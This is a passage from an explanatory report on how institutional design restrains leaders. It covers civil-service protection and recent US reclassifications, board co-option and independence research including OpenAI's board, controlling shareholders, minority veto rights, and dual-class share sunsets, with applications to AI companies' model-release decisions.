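In *Political Research Quarterly*, Dahlström, Lapuente and Jan Teorell analysed a survey of 520 experts from 52 countries. Countries that hired officials on merit had less corruption, even after the researchers allowed for a range of other explanations. Secure careers and internal promotion made no clear difference. *Organizing Leviathan* adds that merit hiring does not tend to go with heavy legal regulation of the civil service, and that some countries combine detailed rules with a thoroughly politicised administration.

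This is weak evidence of causation. Honest governments may be more willing to hire on merit, and wealth or a free press could produce both. Experts who know that a country has little corruption may also assume that it recruits fairly. Fifty-two countries are too few to separate these possibilities with much confidence. The survey also did not measure how often officials exposed politicians or politicians exposed officials, so the theory's central claim, that the two groups watch each other, remains an inference supported by cases such as the Spanish one.

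The survey also seems to contradict the post office study, in which job security mattered and selection did not, probably because the two measure different things. Job security gives postal workers time to gain experience, which makes them better at sorting mail. Corruption depends more on whether anyone has a reason to object, and tenure alone does not give people that reason.

### The cost of protection

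Protected staff can obstruct lawful decisions they dislike, and leaders' complaints about this are fair. When the Trump administration weakened job protection for senior officials in 2026, it argued that supervisors found it very hard to remove poor performers and that some officials deliberately subverted presidential directives (Luhby 2026, *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers*). The administration had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the problem is real. Toral's finding that Brazilian school directors did worse after losing their political connections also supports the complaint.

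The historical studies do not establish how much harm job protection does. Moreira and Pérez could not tell whether customs staff hired by examination worked less hard than patronage appointees. Aneja and Xu found that the gains outweighed the losses in post offices, but they expect the balance to vary with an official's seniority and with how much the political parties disagree about the work. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release takes more judgement than delivering mail, and a head of safety whom nobody can remove might block every release to avoid blame.

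Job protection therefore has the greatest drawbacks in senior posts, but officials who stay silent also do the most harm there. One way to limit the drawbacks is to let someone other than the leader judge whether an official is doing the job badly.

### How long the protection lasts

By 1921 the civil service system had grown to cover about 80% of federal civilian employees. Much of that growth came through presidential orders, which a later president can reverse. In October 2020 Donald Trump created a category called Schedule F to make officials involved in policy easier to dismiss. Joe Biden revoked it soon after taking office, and Trump ordered its revival on the first day of his second term, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees* (2026). The new version, Schedule Policy/Career, became a final rule in February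 2026. The officials it covers are at-will employees, whom the government can dismiss without showing cause.

On June 3, 2026, Trump moved nearly 8,000 posts into Schedule Policy/Career, far fewer than the 50,000 first estimated. Almost all were at the top grade of the ordinary pay scale or above, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. An official said then that there were no plans to add more. By August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). Unions and advocacy groups are challenging the scheme in court.

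Agencies must still fill these posts by broadly competitive methods, so some of the old protection survives. A minister who dismisses an expert cannot simply install a friend in the same post, but may be able to put the friend in another one. The administration has also created Schedule G, a new category for political appointees, and had begun to hire people under it by October 2026, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification*.

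The new rule still forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, but the agencies that employ them will now enforce the ban instead of the Office of Special Counsel, a separate watchdog, according to the government's personnel office (OPM, 2026). An official who reports the head of their own agency would thus have to rely on that agency for protection.

Inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal agencies from within, are the nearest public equivalent to a company's internal auditors. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 of them without giving either. Judge Ana Reyes ruled that September that Trump had plainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them, reasoning that he could have dismissed them again (The Washington Times, 2025). By then Trump had nominated successors to several of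 them, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The leader's *L* (the loss if someone stops the overreach) was close to zero, because a court could declare the dismissals illegal without undoing them.

Some officials had stronger legal protection. The president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, anyway. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit on the president's power was unconstitutional. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished the Federal Reserve, the central bank, from such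 agencies. In a separate case, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court did not let Trump remove one of the bank's governors.

The ruling indirectly puts ordinary civil servants at risk. They appeal dismissals to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members' own protection is now in doubt, according to Texas Standard. In March 2026, before the ruling, the board decided against two dismissed immigration judges, reasoning that even Congress cannot restrict the president's power of removal. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* described the judges' appeal, which a full federal appeals court agreed to hear, as likely to reach the Supreme Court.

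Court rulings have been mixed. In July an appeals court required the CIA to let dismissed officers appeal (Lyskawa, 2026, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). In early December a judge let another dismissed immigration judge's case proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). The courts had therefore not settled how far a president can dismiss career officials in defiance of civil service law.

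The constitutional reasoning in *Slaughter* concerns the president's executive power and does not apply to companies, whose charters can give removal power to almost anyone. But companies share the practical weakness that an official's protection depends on an appeals board, which is independent only if its own members are protected. A leader who can dismiss the board's members does not need to take away the official's rights.

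### Who controls the next job

Protection from dismissal may not be enough to make a company's head of safety or internal audit independent. The Spanish officials had such protection and still kept quiet, because the party could affect their future careers.

Suppose a chief executive cannot dismiss the head of safety but decides who gets a more senior post. The head of safety values that promotion at 60 and has an even chance of it, provided they stay on good terms with the chief executive. Opposing a release would forfeit that chance, an expected loss of 0.5 × 60 = 30. If they value successful opposition at 100 and have a 0.2 chance of succeeding, the expected benefit is 20, so they stay quiet even though they cannot be dismissed. If the directors decide on the promotion and do not hold the objection against the candidate, objecting no longer carries that expected loss.

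Directors could go further and appoint the head of safety for a single fixed term, with severance pay that the chief executive cannot withhold and no later job under that executive. This removes any hope of reappointment or reward, but it makes the next employer more important. A head of safety who expects to move to one of the company's investors or suppliers has a new reason to be agreeable, while one who expects to return to a university, an audit firm or a regulator may gain reputation from a well-founded objection. Dahlström and Lapuente's argument suggests choosing people whose standing depends on professional colleagues outside the company.

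The chief executive should still be able to complain. If the head of safety is lazy or blocks releases without good reason, the executive has a strong incentive to collect evidence and take it to the directors, who can then decide whether to remove the head of safety. Each side could gain by exposing the other's failings, as the theory requires.

The case of the inspectors general shows that the remedy for an unlawful dismissal matters as much as the rule against it. A company's charter could provide that dismissing the head of safety without the directors' consent has no effect, so that the head of safety keeps the post, the staff and access to the models during any dispute. A right to compensation two years later would come too late to stop a release planned for the next week. Complaints of retaliation should go to someone outside the chief executive's line of command. These arrangements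 rely on directors being willing to side with the head of safety against the chief executive.

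## Whether independent boards restrain chief executives

A board of directors has more legal power over a chief executive than anyone else inside a company. It can dismiss the executive, cut their pay, block an acquisition, hire outside investigators or insist on more evidence before a release. Boards seldom dismiss chief executives. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed firms of all sizes, from 1996 to 2010. In an average year, 2.5% of them lost a chief executive younger than 60, the study's rough test for a forced departure. Many of the other executives presumably deserved to stay, but directors also have reasons to keep one who does not.

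Most directors have other jobs, and the chief executive's staff write the papers the board reads. If the staff soften bad news, the directors may never learn there is anything to object to.

Directors also value their seats, which bring pay, contacts and prestige. Chen, Goergen and colleagues found in *CEO and director compensation, CEO turnover and institutional investors* that British companies with unusually well-paid directors were less likely to replace the chief executive, and that poor share performance made less difference to the decision. The pattern was weaker where institutions such as pension funds owned more of the shares. These findings are consistent with the idea that directors avoid challenging the chief executive to protect their own seats, but they do not prove it.

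Concern for their reputations can make directors more or less willing to dismiss a failing executive, because the dismissal may make them look vigilant or draw attention to their mistake in hiring that person. A director who sees trouble coming can also resign quietly, which protects the director's name but leaves the board with one fewer critic. A director who stays to oppose the executive has to win a vote. On a board of ten, that requires the support of five colleagues, so the chance of success depends mostly on what the others privately think. Even if the director wins, a controlling shareholder can replace the whole majority afterwards.

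### How success buys a friendlier board

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), by the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, explains how a board can lose its independence without anyone behaving badly. In their model, the existing directors and the chief executive negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who fills each vacancy, and the executive prefers candidates who are more averse to monitoring. The executive's bargaining power depends on how able the directors think the executive is compared with possible successors, and they revise that estimate as results come in.

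In a hypothetical example, the directors think the chief executive is worth 120 to the company and the best available replacement is worth 100. The executive can extract up to 20 in concessions, such as higher pay and the appointment of a sympathetic director, before the directors would do better with the replacement. If two good years raise the directors' estimate to 150, the limit rises to 50. If a bad year lowers the estimate to 95, the executive has no bargaining power.

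The board is therefore weakest when the chief executive looks most successful. In an AI company, that could be just after its models overtake its rivals', when the next release decision may matter most. Rules about who chooses directors are more likely to work if the company adopts them before its leader becomes hard to replace.

The model also implies that boards are hard to study. If success leads to friendly boards, companies with friendly boards may perform well even though the friendliness harms them, so a simple comparison between companies would not reveal the harm.

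Some of the evidence fits the bargaining model. Graham, Kim and Leary, in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, found that boards become more independent when a new chief executive arrives and less so as the executive's tenure lengthens, and that this decline is steeper after good performance. But the effect of tenure was small, much smaller than boards' tendency to stay as they were. When companies hired a chief executive from outside, independence fell and later rose, which the bargaining model does not readily explain.

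Graham and colleagues also found that share prices rose when powerful chief executives died in office. The timing of a death rarely depends on the company's results, so these deaths are better evidence than ordinary departures. Investors evidently thought that some of these executives had stayed too long and that their boards would not have removed them.

### Whom the chief executive helps to choose

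Until the early 2000s, many chief executives had a formal role in choosing the people who would supervise them. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) counted chief executives as involved if they sat on the nominating committee, which proposes directors, or if the company had no such committee. Companies with involved chief executives appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" ones, who are outsiders with conflicts of interest, such as a lawyer whose firm works for the company.

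Share prices also responded less favourably to a new independent director when the chief executive had been involved in the selection. Investors seem to have trusted these directors' independence less. None of this establishes that the executive's involvement made boards more compliant, because a dominant executive might both sit on the nominating committee and get a compliant board by other means.

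Chief executives' formal involvement in choosing directors almost vanished after the stock exchanges required independent nominating committees. Using Shivdasani and Yermack's measure, Coles and colleagues found that it fell from about 54% of companies in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010. Informal influence is harder to abolish, because a chief executive can still suggest names and approve the list of candidates, and shareholders almost always elect those candidates.

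That influence can survive through friendship. Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate examined social ties between directors and chief executives in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012). To separate cause from effect, they used changes in those ties that followed a director's death or retirement, since chief executives do not usually arrange these events. Ties to the chief executive lowered a company's value, particularly where little else restrained the executive. Companies with more ties also made more acquisitions that destroyed value. The result resembles Xu's finding on connected colonial governors.

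### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

The investor Carl Icahn once complained that directors are "cronies appointed by the very CEOs they're supposed to be watching". Coles and colleagues turned the complaint into a number. They call a director co-opted if the director joined the board after the current chief executive took office, and define

*co-option = number of co-opted directors ÷ board size*

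The measure runs from 0 to 1 and does not account for friendship, money or legal independence. It rests only on the assumption that the chief executive probably had some say in appointments made during their own tenure. The average in the S&P 1500 was 0.47. On average, 69% of directors were independent by the usual test, but only about a third of the board was both independent and appointed before the chief executive took office.

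Co-option had its largest effect on dismissals. Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor share returns. When co-option was one standard deviation (0.32) above average, the link between returns and dismissal was almost two-thirds weaker, and on a board made up entirely of co-opted directors it nearly disappeared. The same increase in co-option went with pay about 7% higher, or roughly $345,000 a year, but with no matching increase in how much the executive's wealth depended on results. Capital spending was also about 3% higher, although this finding did not hold when the researchers compared companies within an industry instead of following each company over time.

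The usual measure of board independence explained little of this and had no clear effect on how dismissals of chief executives responded to company results. Independent directors who joined under the current chief executive were associated with weak monitoring, much like directors who were not independent. Independent directors who were already on the board when the chief executive took over, many of whom had helped hire that executive, were associated with stricter monitoring.

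Most of these estimates follow the same company over time, which rules out explanations based on its fixed traits, such as its industry. Coles and colleagues also checked that co-option was not just a sign of a long-serving executive or inexperienced directors. They could not rule out other changes within a company, such as the bargaining that Hermalin and Weisbach describe. In dismissal decisions, co-opted boards responded less to poor share returns, but at a given level of performance, departures were more common when co-option was higher. This may be because co-option tends to peak at the end of an executive's tenure. The results therefore do not show that chief executives with co-opted boards are safer overall.

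### When the stock exchanges required independence

The best evidence comes from rules imposed on companies. After the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and a fully independent nominating committee. Many companies already complied, so researchers could compare them with those that had to change their boards.

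Guo and Masulis (2015), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, compared companies that had to make their boards or nominating committees more independent with companies that already met the rules. Forced departures of chief executives became more sensitive to performance in the first group, relative to the second. Making the nominating committee more independent had an effect even where the board already had an independent majority, and a larger effect where the chief executive had sat on the committee. These results support the concern about chief executives who help choose directors, and the study's design is much stronger than Shivdasani and Yermack's.

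Coles and colleagues used the same reform to test the effects of co-option. Companies short of independent directors usually added new ones, who joined under the sitting chief executive, so the reform raised co-option along with independence. When the researchers isolated the reform's effect through co-option, they again found weaker monitoring and higher pay, but the effect on investment was less certain.

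Both results can be true, because Guo and Masulis estimated the effect of the whole reform, including the new committees, while Coles and colleagues tried to estimate one part of it. A new independent director may watch the chief executive more closely than an insider would, but less closely than a director who joined the board before the chief executive took office.

Dah and Hurst (2016), however, reported in *Board composition, CEO turnover and firm value* that after the reform, boards dominated by independent directors were less likely to remove a chief executive for poor performance, and that changes in board composition were associated with lower company value. Comparing the years before and after 2002 is less reliable than comparing affected companies with unaffected ones, because much else changed at the time. Audit rules tightened, executives had to certify their accounts and the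 press paid more attention to boards. The comparison between companies is also imperfect if those changes affected noncompliant companies more. Guo and Masulis's design is more convincing, but the disagreement is a reason not to expect too much from a legal quota.

Even if most of an AI company's directors are independent, the board can become friendlier to the chief executive each year if the chief executive proposes the candidates to the nominating committee.

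### Co-option on OpenAI's board

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of its commercial company, so the foundation's board is the natural one to measure. In mid-2026 OpenAI listed eight members, seven of whom were independent; the eighth was Altman. The foundation then added David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the financial company BNY, as Dina (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, bringing the published board to eleven.

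Altman has been chief executive since 2019, according to BTW Media's *Who is on the OpenAI board of directors*. Older lists help to date when the other directors joined. *Non-profit motives*, from November 2023, names the six directors in office just before the board dismissed Altman, and *OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) lists the members in March 2024.

| Director | Joined the board | Co-opted? |
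|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Before November 2023; a co-founder | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Before November 2023 | Counted as no |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Between November 2023 and March 2024 | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Yes |
| Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi | After March 2024 | Yes |
| David Vélez, Robin Vince | July 2026 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Yes |

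Nine of the eleven directors, or 82%, are co-opted. The share would be 91% if D'Angelo joined after Altman became chief executive. Even 82% is about one standard deviation above the average that Coles and colleagues found. At most one director, D'Angelo, is both independent and was in place before Altman took charge. That is 9% of the board, compared with about a third at the average listed company. Kolter and Christiano attend the commercial company's board only as non-voting observers, so seven of its nine voting members, or 78%, are co-opted.

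These numbers do not show that Altman controls the board. Co-option is based on when directors joined and assumes that the chief executive influenced their selection, but some of these directors joined in the aftermath of a fight over whether Altman should stay. The measure also does not account for directors' views, so Christiano counts the same as a friend of Altman's would. Yet on joining, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

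The measure also counts every seat equally, though Kolter and Christiano both sit on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which makes the final decision on releases of new models. It omits who can remove a director, which may matter more than who chose the director if Madison's argument about judges applies to directors.

The measure also doesn't capture how directors left, which is less reassuring. Four of the six directors in office before Altman's dismissal have gone, and the figure would be the same if they had all retired peacefully. A new director who knows how the last confrontation ended may be more reluctant to start another. The S&P 1500 estimates also can't be applied precisely to OpenAI, because it has no publicly traded shares and therefore no stock returns for its directors to respond to.

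### Why a closely watched executive says less

Tougher boards can make chief executives less candid. Directors advise chief executives as well as judging them, and they need candour to advise well. An executive who admits to being stuck on a problem gets help, but also gives the directors a reason to look for somebody better. In 2007 the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argued that shareholders may therefore gain from a "friendly" board, which monitors less closely so that the chief executive will tell it more.

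AI changes the relationship between chief executives and boards, because an executive can now get help without revealing to anyone that they need it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who finds a potential deal or project of unknown difficulty and tries to assess it. An executive who fails can consult an AI system privately or ask the board, which gives good advice but learns that the executive could not assess the project alone. A "tough" board replaces an executive who asks for help, while a "weak" one keeps them. Shareholders choose in advance how likely the board is to be tough.

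A simplified version shows how this works. Let *a* be the chance that the board solves the problem, *k* the chance that the AI system does, *w* the executive's bonus for success, *V* the value of keeping the job and *p* the chance that the board is tough. Going to the board is worth *a · w* + (1 − *p*) · *V* to the executive. Asking the AI system is worth *k · w* + *V*, because the board never learns of the failure. The executive therefore goes to the board only if

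*(a − k) · w ≥ p · V*

Suppose the board solves 90% of such problems, the bonus is 100 and the job is worth 200 to the executive. Without AI, the executive will be open with the board if the chance that the board is tough is at most 45% (0.9 × 100 ÷ 200). If an AI system can solve half the problems, the limit falls to 20% ((0.9 − 0.5) × 100 ÷ 200). Shareholders who want the executive to stay open must then accept a board that is much less likely to dismiss the executive.

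Ferreira and Li find that the executive does not gain from this security, because shareholders can cut pay by just enough to offset the lower risk of dismissal. The company, however, is worth less. AI that merely makes the executive more skilled raises the company's value, but it also leads to a friendlier board. A more capable executive needs a smaller bonus to make an effort, and so has less reason to risk asking the directors. In the example, a bonus of 80 instead of 100 would lower the limit from 20% to 16%.

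Directors can also use AI, which offsets part of the damage in the model. If AI raised the board's success rate from 90% to 100%, the limit in the example would rise from 20% to 25%, still far below the original 45%. Ferreira and Li conclude that AI would have to improve directors' abilities considerably more than the executive's to reverse the effect. At an AI developer, AI seems more likely to help the chief executive more, since the chief executive may have unreleased models and a large staff to run them. Giving directors the same models, and a few staff of their own who know how to use them, would at least narrow the gap.

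The argument fails once AI gives better advice than the board. The executive then has no reason to consult the directors, and making them friendlier yields no extra information. Ferreira and Li assume that boards still give better advice than AI, but that assumption becomes less safe with each generation of models, at least for problems that depend on analysis.

Ferreira and Li offer a theory of what shareholders should do, and they do not test whether boards have become friendlier since executives began using AI. Their theory also assumes that the board learns about problems only when the chief executive raises them. If a head of safety reports directly to the board, the directors can be tougher, because they rely less on the chief executive for information. A friendly board may lead an executive who is stuck on a problem to confide in it, but it does little to prevent deliberate concealment,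 because an executive who wants to hide a safety warning has no reason to consult any board.

### Where the evidence is strong and where it is thin

The evidence that independent boards restrain chief executives is strongest for dismissals. A rule imposed from outside the company made dismissals depend more on performance, and research on co-option supports the same conclusion. Findings on pay and acquisitions agree, but they rely more on comparisons in which the company and its chief executive helped choose the board.

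In their survey of the research, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) found that the make-up of a board was unrelated to company performance, while larger boards were associated with worse performance. The make-up of the board did correlate with decisions to replace the chief executive, buy other companies, set executive pay and adopt poison pills, which are defences against a hostile takeover. One possible explanation for the lack of a link with performance is that independent directors monitor better but know less about the business, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Another is that companies already have the kind of board that suits them.

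Independent boards can be a useful restraint even if they have little effect on average performance, because a board that prevents one disaster in twenty years would hardly affect average returns in the other nineteen. A more serious limitation is that most of this research counts dismissing a chief executive after the share price falls as good monitoring. A reckless release might raise the share price, so directors who respond promptly to bad returns could see nothing to correct. Some later research, however, links co-opted directors with corporate wrongdoing, especially breaches of environmental and workplace rules, which is closer to overreach than poor stock returns are.

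Co-opted boards may also have benefits. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* explains that directors who shield an executive from short-term pressure may make it easier to pursue long projects and to innovate. Coles and colleagues found preliminary signs that co-option was associated with higher market value in companies that depend heavily on research or face unusual risks specific to them. AI developers fit that description well. Their shareholders may therefore have sound financial reasons to prefer a board that trusts the chief executive, even when a less trusting board would be safer for people outside the company.

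## Restraining a controlling shareholder

A chief executive who owns few shares has to win over the board gradually, as seats open up, and loses bargaining power after a bad year. A controlling shareholder can elect the entire board at one annual meeting. A director may therefore count as independent but keep the seat only while the controlling shareholder approves.

### Why independent directors defer to a controller

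*Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani, explains why independent directors, the usual safeguard, fail to restrain a controlling shareholder. Directors who ignore investors risk losing the next election when thousands of investors share the votes, but when one person has most of the votes, directors answer to that person. The other shareholders, called public investors, cannot elect or remove directors, so directors gain little by protecting them.

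If a controller can replace directors at will, *c* rises in the overseer's calculation and *s* falls towards zero. Controllers seldom need to threaten anyone, though one at Dole Food threatened a director who had opposed a deal the controller wanted. Bebchuk and Hamdani expect a well-advised controller to give some other reason for removing a director, or not to nominate the director again.

Delaware's courts have long worried that directors depend on a controlling shareholder for their seats, but they have not treated this dependence as decisive. In a 2004 case about Martha Stewart's company, the state's Supreme Court held that her 94% of the votes did not by itself create reasonable doubt about a director's independence. Judges have looked for other ties, such as a private plane that a director owned jointly with the controller. Bebchuk and Hamdani think that depending on the controller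 for a seat is enough to cast doubt on a director's independence.

A controlling shareholder with a large stake in a company has the motive and the power to remove a lazy or reckless manager, which scattered shareholders often lack. This benefit disappears when the controller is also the chief executive, as at Meta and SpaceX, because the manager then controls their own dismissal.

### How small a stake can control a company

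Suppose that founders' shares carry ten votes each and everybody else's carry one. If the founders own a fraction *x* of all shares, they have a majority of votes when

*10x > 1 − x*

which means that *x* must exceed 1/11, or about 9.1%. In a company with 1,000 shares, founders with 91 of them cast 910 votes, and the owners of the other 909 shares cast 909.

Non-voting shares lower the minimum further. Suppose the company gives every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they hold, and the founders sell all their non-voting shares. The founders still win every vote by 910 to 909, but they own 91 shares out of 2,000, or less than 5% of the company.

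A controller with a small stake has more to gain from deals that hurt the company. Suppose a deal, such as buying a struggling business from the controller at too high a price, costs the company $100 million and brings the controller $20 million privately. A controller who owned half the company would lose $50 million on their shares to gain $20 million, so they would reject the deal. One who owned 9.1% would lose only $9.1 million on their shares, for a net gain of $10.9 million.

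The arithmetic is less informative about a dangerous release, because a founder with 9.1% of the shares bears only 9.1% of any resulting fine but also receives only 9.1% of the profit.

### Directors whom public investors help choose

Bebchuk and Hamdani would keep independent directors but change who chooses some of them. The controller would still appoint most of the board and set the company's strategy. A few "enhanced-independence" directors, answerable at least partly to public investors, would have the main say over decisions in which the controller's interests differ sharply from other shareholders', such as a purchase from another of the controller's companies.

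Bebchuk and Hamdani think public investors should at least be able to veto a director's first appointment, re-election and early removal. If a controller had 60% of the votes, a candidate would need an ordinary majority and also a majority of the remaining 40%. They prefer a stronger version, in which the controller and public investors must agree on the first appointment but public investors alone decide on re-election and removal. A director would then owe the controller something for the appointment but have no reason to fear the controller afterwards, which is close to Madison's argument about judges.

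Several countries and one stock exchange have tried versions of the idea, which Bebchuk and Hamdani compared as they stood in 2017.

| System | Who decides the first appointment | Who can remove the director early |
|---|---|---|
| United States, usual rule | Controller | Controller |
| United Kingdom, 2014 listing rules | Controller, with a veto for public investors | Controller |
| Italy | Public investors, for at least one seat | Controller |
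| Israel | Controller, with a veto for public investors | Controller, with a veto for public investors |
| American Stock Exchange, 1976 to the mid-1980s | Holders of low-vote shares, for at least a quarter of the board | Holders of low-vote shares |

In Italy, shareholders who own enough shares can propose their own list of board candidates, and by law companies cannot set that threshold above 2.5%. At least one seat goes to the minority list with the most votes, provided it has no link to the majority's list. A 2013 study found that investors put forward minority lists in only 40% of elections. The controller can also remove the minority's director, which makes the system weaker than it first appears.

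Israel requires at least two "external directors", who serve three-year terms and can win re-election twice. Public investors can veto a candidate. Since an amendment that Bebchuk and Hamdani helped bring about, these investors can also re-elect an external director whom the controller wants to drop. Hamdani and Yishay Yafeh, of the Hebrew University's business school, had found earlier that institutional investors in Israel did not vote in director elections even when they had a veto.

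Britain's veto was more of a delay, because if the two votes conflicted, the company could hold another after 90 days and pass it with an ordinary majority.

Opponents argue that such directors would weaken the controller, divide the board or serve a few opportunistic investors. Limiting the directors' role to decisions where the controller has a conflict of interest answers much of this objection, but it also limits what they could do in an AI company. A hasty model release is usually a matter of strategy, which Bebchuk and Hamdani want to leave to the controller. A company could also require these directors' consent for high-risk releases. But the directors would still depend on investors for their seats, and investors may want the release as much as the controller does. To protect people outside the company, somebody other than shareholders would have to choose at least some of the directors.

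### A veto over the controller's pay

Public investors can also vote directly on a decision in which the controller has a conflict of interest. Fried, Kamar and Yafeh (2019), in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling*, tested this using a 2011 reform in Israel. (Tunnelling means extracting value from a company at other shareholders' expense.) Before the reform, pay for controllers and their relatives needed the support of only a third of the minority shareholders, and one approval lasted indefinitely. Afterwards, it needed the support of a majority of them, and a new vote every three years.

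The reform did not change the approval rules for other executives, so the researchers could compare their pay with that of controllers and their relatives within the same companies. The pay records covered about 4,900 executives at 554 companies from 2008 to 2015. After the reform, controllers and their relatives earned 13–17% less than they otherwise would have. At companies whose first deadline fell in 2011, which had the least time to prepare, the reduction was about 20%.

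Rami Levy, who controlled and ran a supermarket chain, halved his bonus to win the vote, and his pay fell by 26%. Ilan Ben Dov, who controlled a mobile phone holding company, took an 83% pay cut. Others left or worked for little or nothing. The share of controllers and their relatives who dropped off their companies' lists of top earners rose from 6% a year to between 9% and 12%, while the rate for other executives did not rise. Of the roughly 300 who dropped off after the reform, about 50 stayed in their jobs for little or no pay, and executives with no connection to the controller replaced about 30.

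The three-year deadline probably accounted for much of the effect. An ordinary veto only blocks changes, so an overpaid controller can keep their current pay by not asking for more. In Israel, an overpaid controller who did not ask for approval lost nearly all of the pay. The same design could apply to other powers. For example, a founder's extra votes could lapse every few years unless the other shareholders renewed them.

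Fried and colleagues found no sign that controllers made up the loss through dividends or other deals, although they had data on other deals for only 108 companies. The effect on pay was smaller and less certain when they looked only at each company's two best-paid executives. They also found no significant rise in company value. The veto stopped some controllers from taking money, but the study provides no evidence that it changed how they ran their companies.

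### What happens at companies with multi-class shares

Research on multi-class shares is mostly about whether they are good for investors, not whether they are safe for everyone else. It is still the best evidence on how people behave when they control far more of a company than they own.

*Extreme Governance*, a 2010 paper by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, used American companies with two classes of shares to separate the effect of owning more of a company from that of having more of its votes. Companies were worth more where insiders owned more and less where insiders had more votes, which fits the arithmetic of the overpriced purchase. Because struggling companies might be more likely to have two classes of shares, the researchers also estimated the effects using outside predictors of which companies adopt them. These estimates were about the same size but statistically less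 certain.

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, reports that as the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership widened, chief executives earned more and companies more often made acquisitions that lost shareholders money. Investors also valued the companies' cash holdings less, and capital spending added less to shareholder value. AI developers take their largest risks in capital spending. Meta alone has forecast $135 billion to $145 billion of it for 2026, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*.

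Recent stock market returns favour founder control. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, studied technology companies that went public from 1980 onwards and compared their returns in the three years after listing with those of similar stocks. Companies with multi-class shares did better by about 19 percentage points, but those with a single class did worse by 2.4 points (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). His data also show that in 2025, 41% of American companies that went public used multi-class shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Of the 31 technology companies that went public that year, 15 used them.

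These returns don't establish that extra votes help a company. Investors are often keenest to back the founders who can insist on extra votes, so the shares may perform well because of the founder, despite the extra votes. The returns also cover only three years. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that dual-class companies are worth more than similar single-class companies when they list, but the advantage fades and on average disappears within roughly six to nine years.

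The effect of age helps reconcile the two sets of results. A founder's judgement may be most valuable while the company is young, and the harm from being unable to replace the founder grows later. But averages are a poor guide to any one company. Google, which listed in 2004, and Meta, which listed in 2012, have both grown enormously since the age at which the typical advantage disappears.

### Sunsets and the founders' reply

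A sunset ends special voting rights at a set time or event. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, wants these rights to end within seven years of a company's listing unless the holders of each share class vote to extend them. It asked SpaceX for such a sunset in a June 2026 letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, but its first request was for a single share class with one vote per share.

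Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, argue that permanent control should worry even people who trust the founder. A founder may be the best possible leader at 54, Musk's age when they wrote, and a poor one at 74 or 84. Control may also pass to heirs or trustees whom nobody chose for their ability, and SpaceX had not disclosed who they would be. Permanent control also doesn't oblige the founder to pay attention to the company. Musk spent long periods away from Tesla while buying Twitter and later while working for the US government.

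Founders argue that control lets them ignore quarterly results. According to Webull, Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he needed to be able to focus on the long term, meaning five to ten years. The argument has some force for an AI developer, because a founder whom nobody can dismiss could hold back a profitable but dangerous model for a year, while an ordinary chief executive might lose the job for doing so. But nobody could dismiss the founder for releasing the model either, so control makes the company's safety depend on one person's judgement.

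A horizon of five to ten years also does not require permanent control. A ten-year sunset would cover it, and a founder who had succeeded by then could ask shareholders for more time. But if the most dangerous decisions about AI come in the next few years, a sunset that takes effect in 2033 will not restrain the people who make them. A sunset also gives power to ordinary shareholders, who have no special reason to be more careful about harm to outsiders.

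Companies can avoid some of the delay by tying a sunset to an event, such as the founder's departure or the sale of most of the founder's shares. They have to adopt either kind of sunset early, because a founder who already has a majority of votes can usually block it.

### Zuckerberg at Meta

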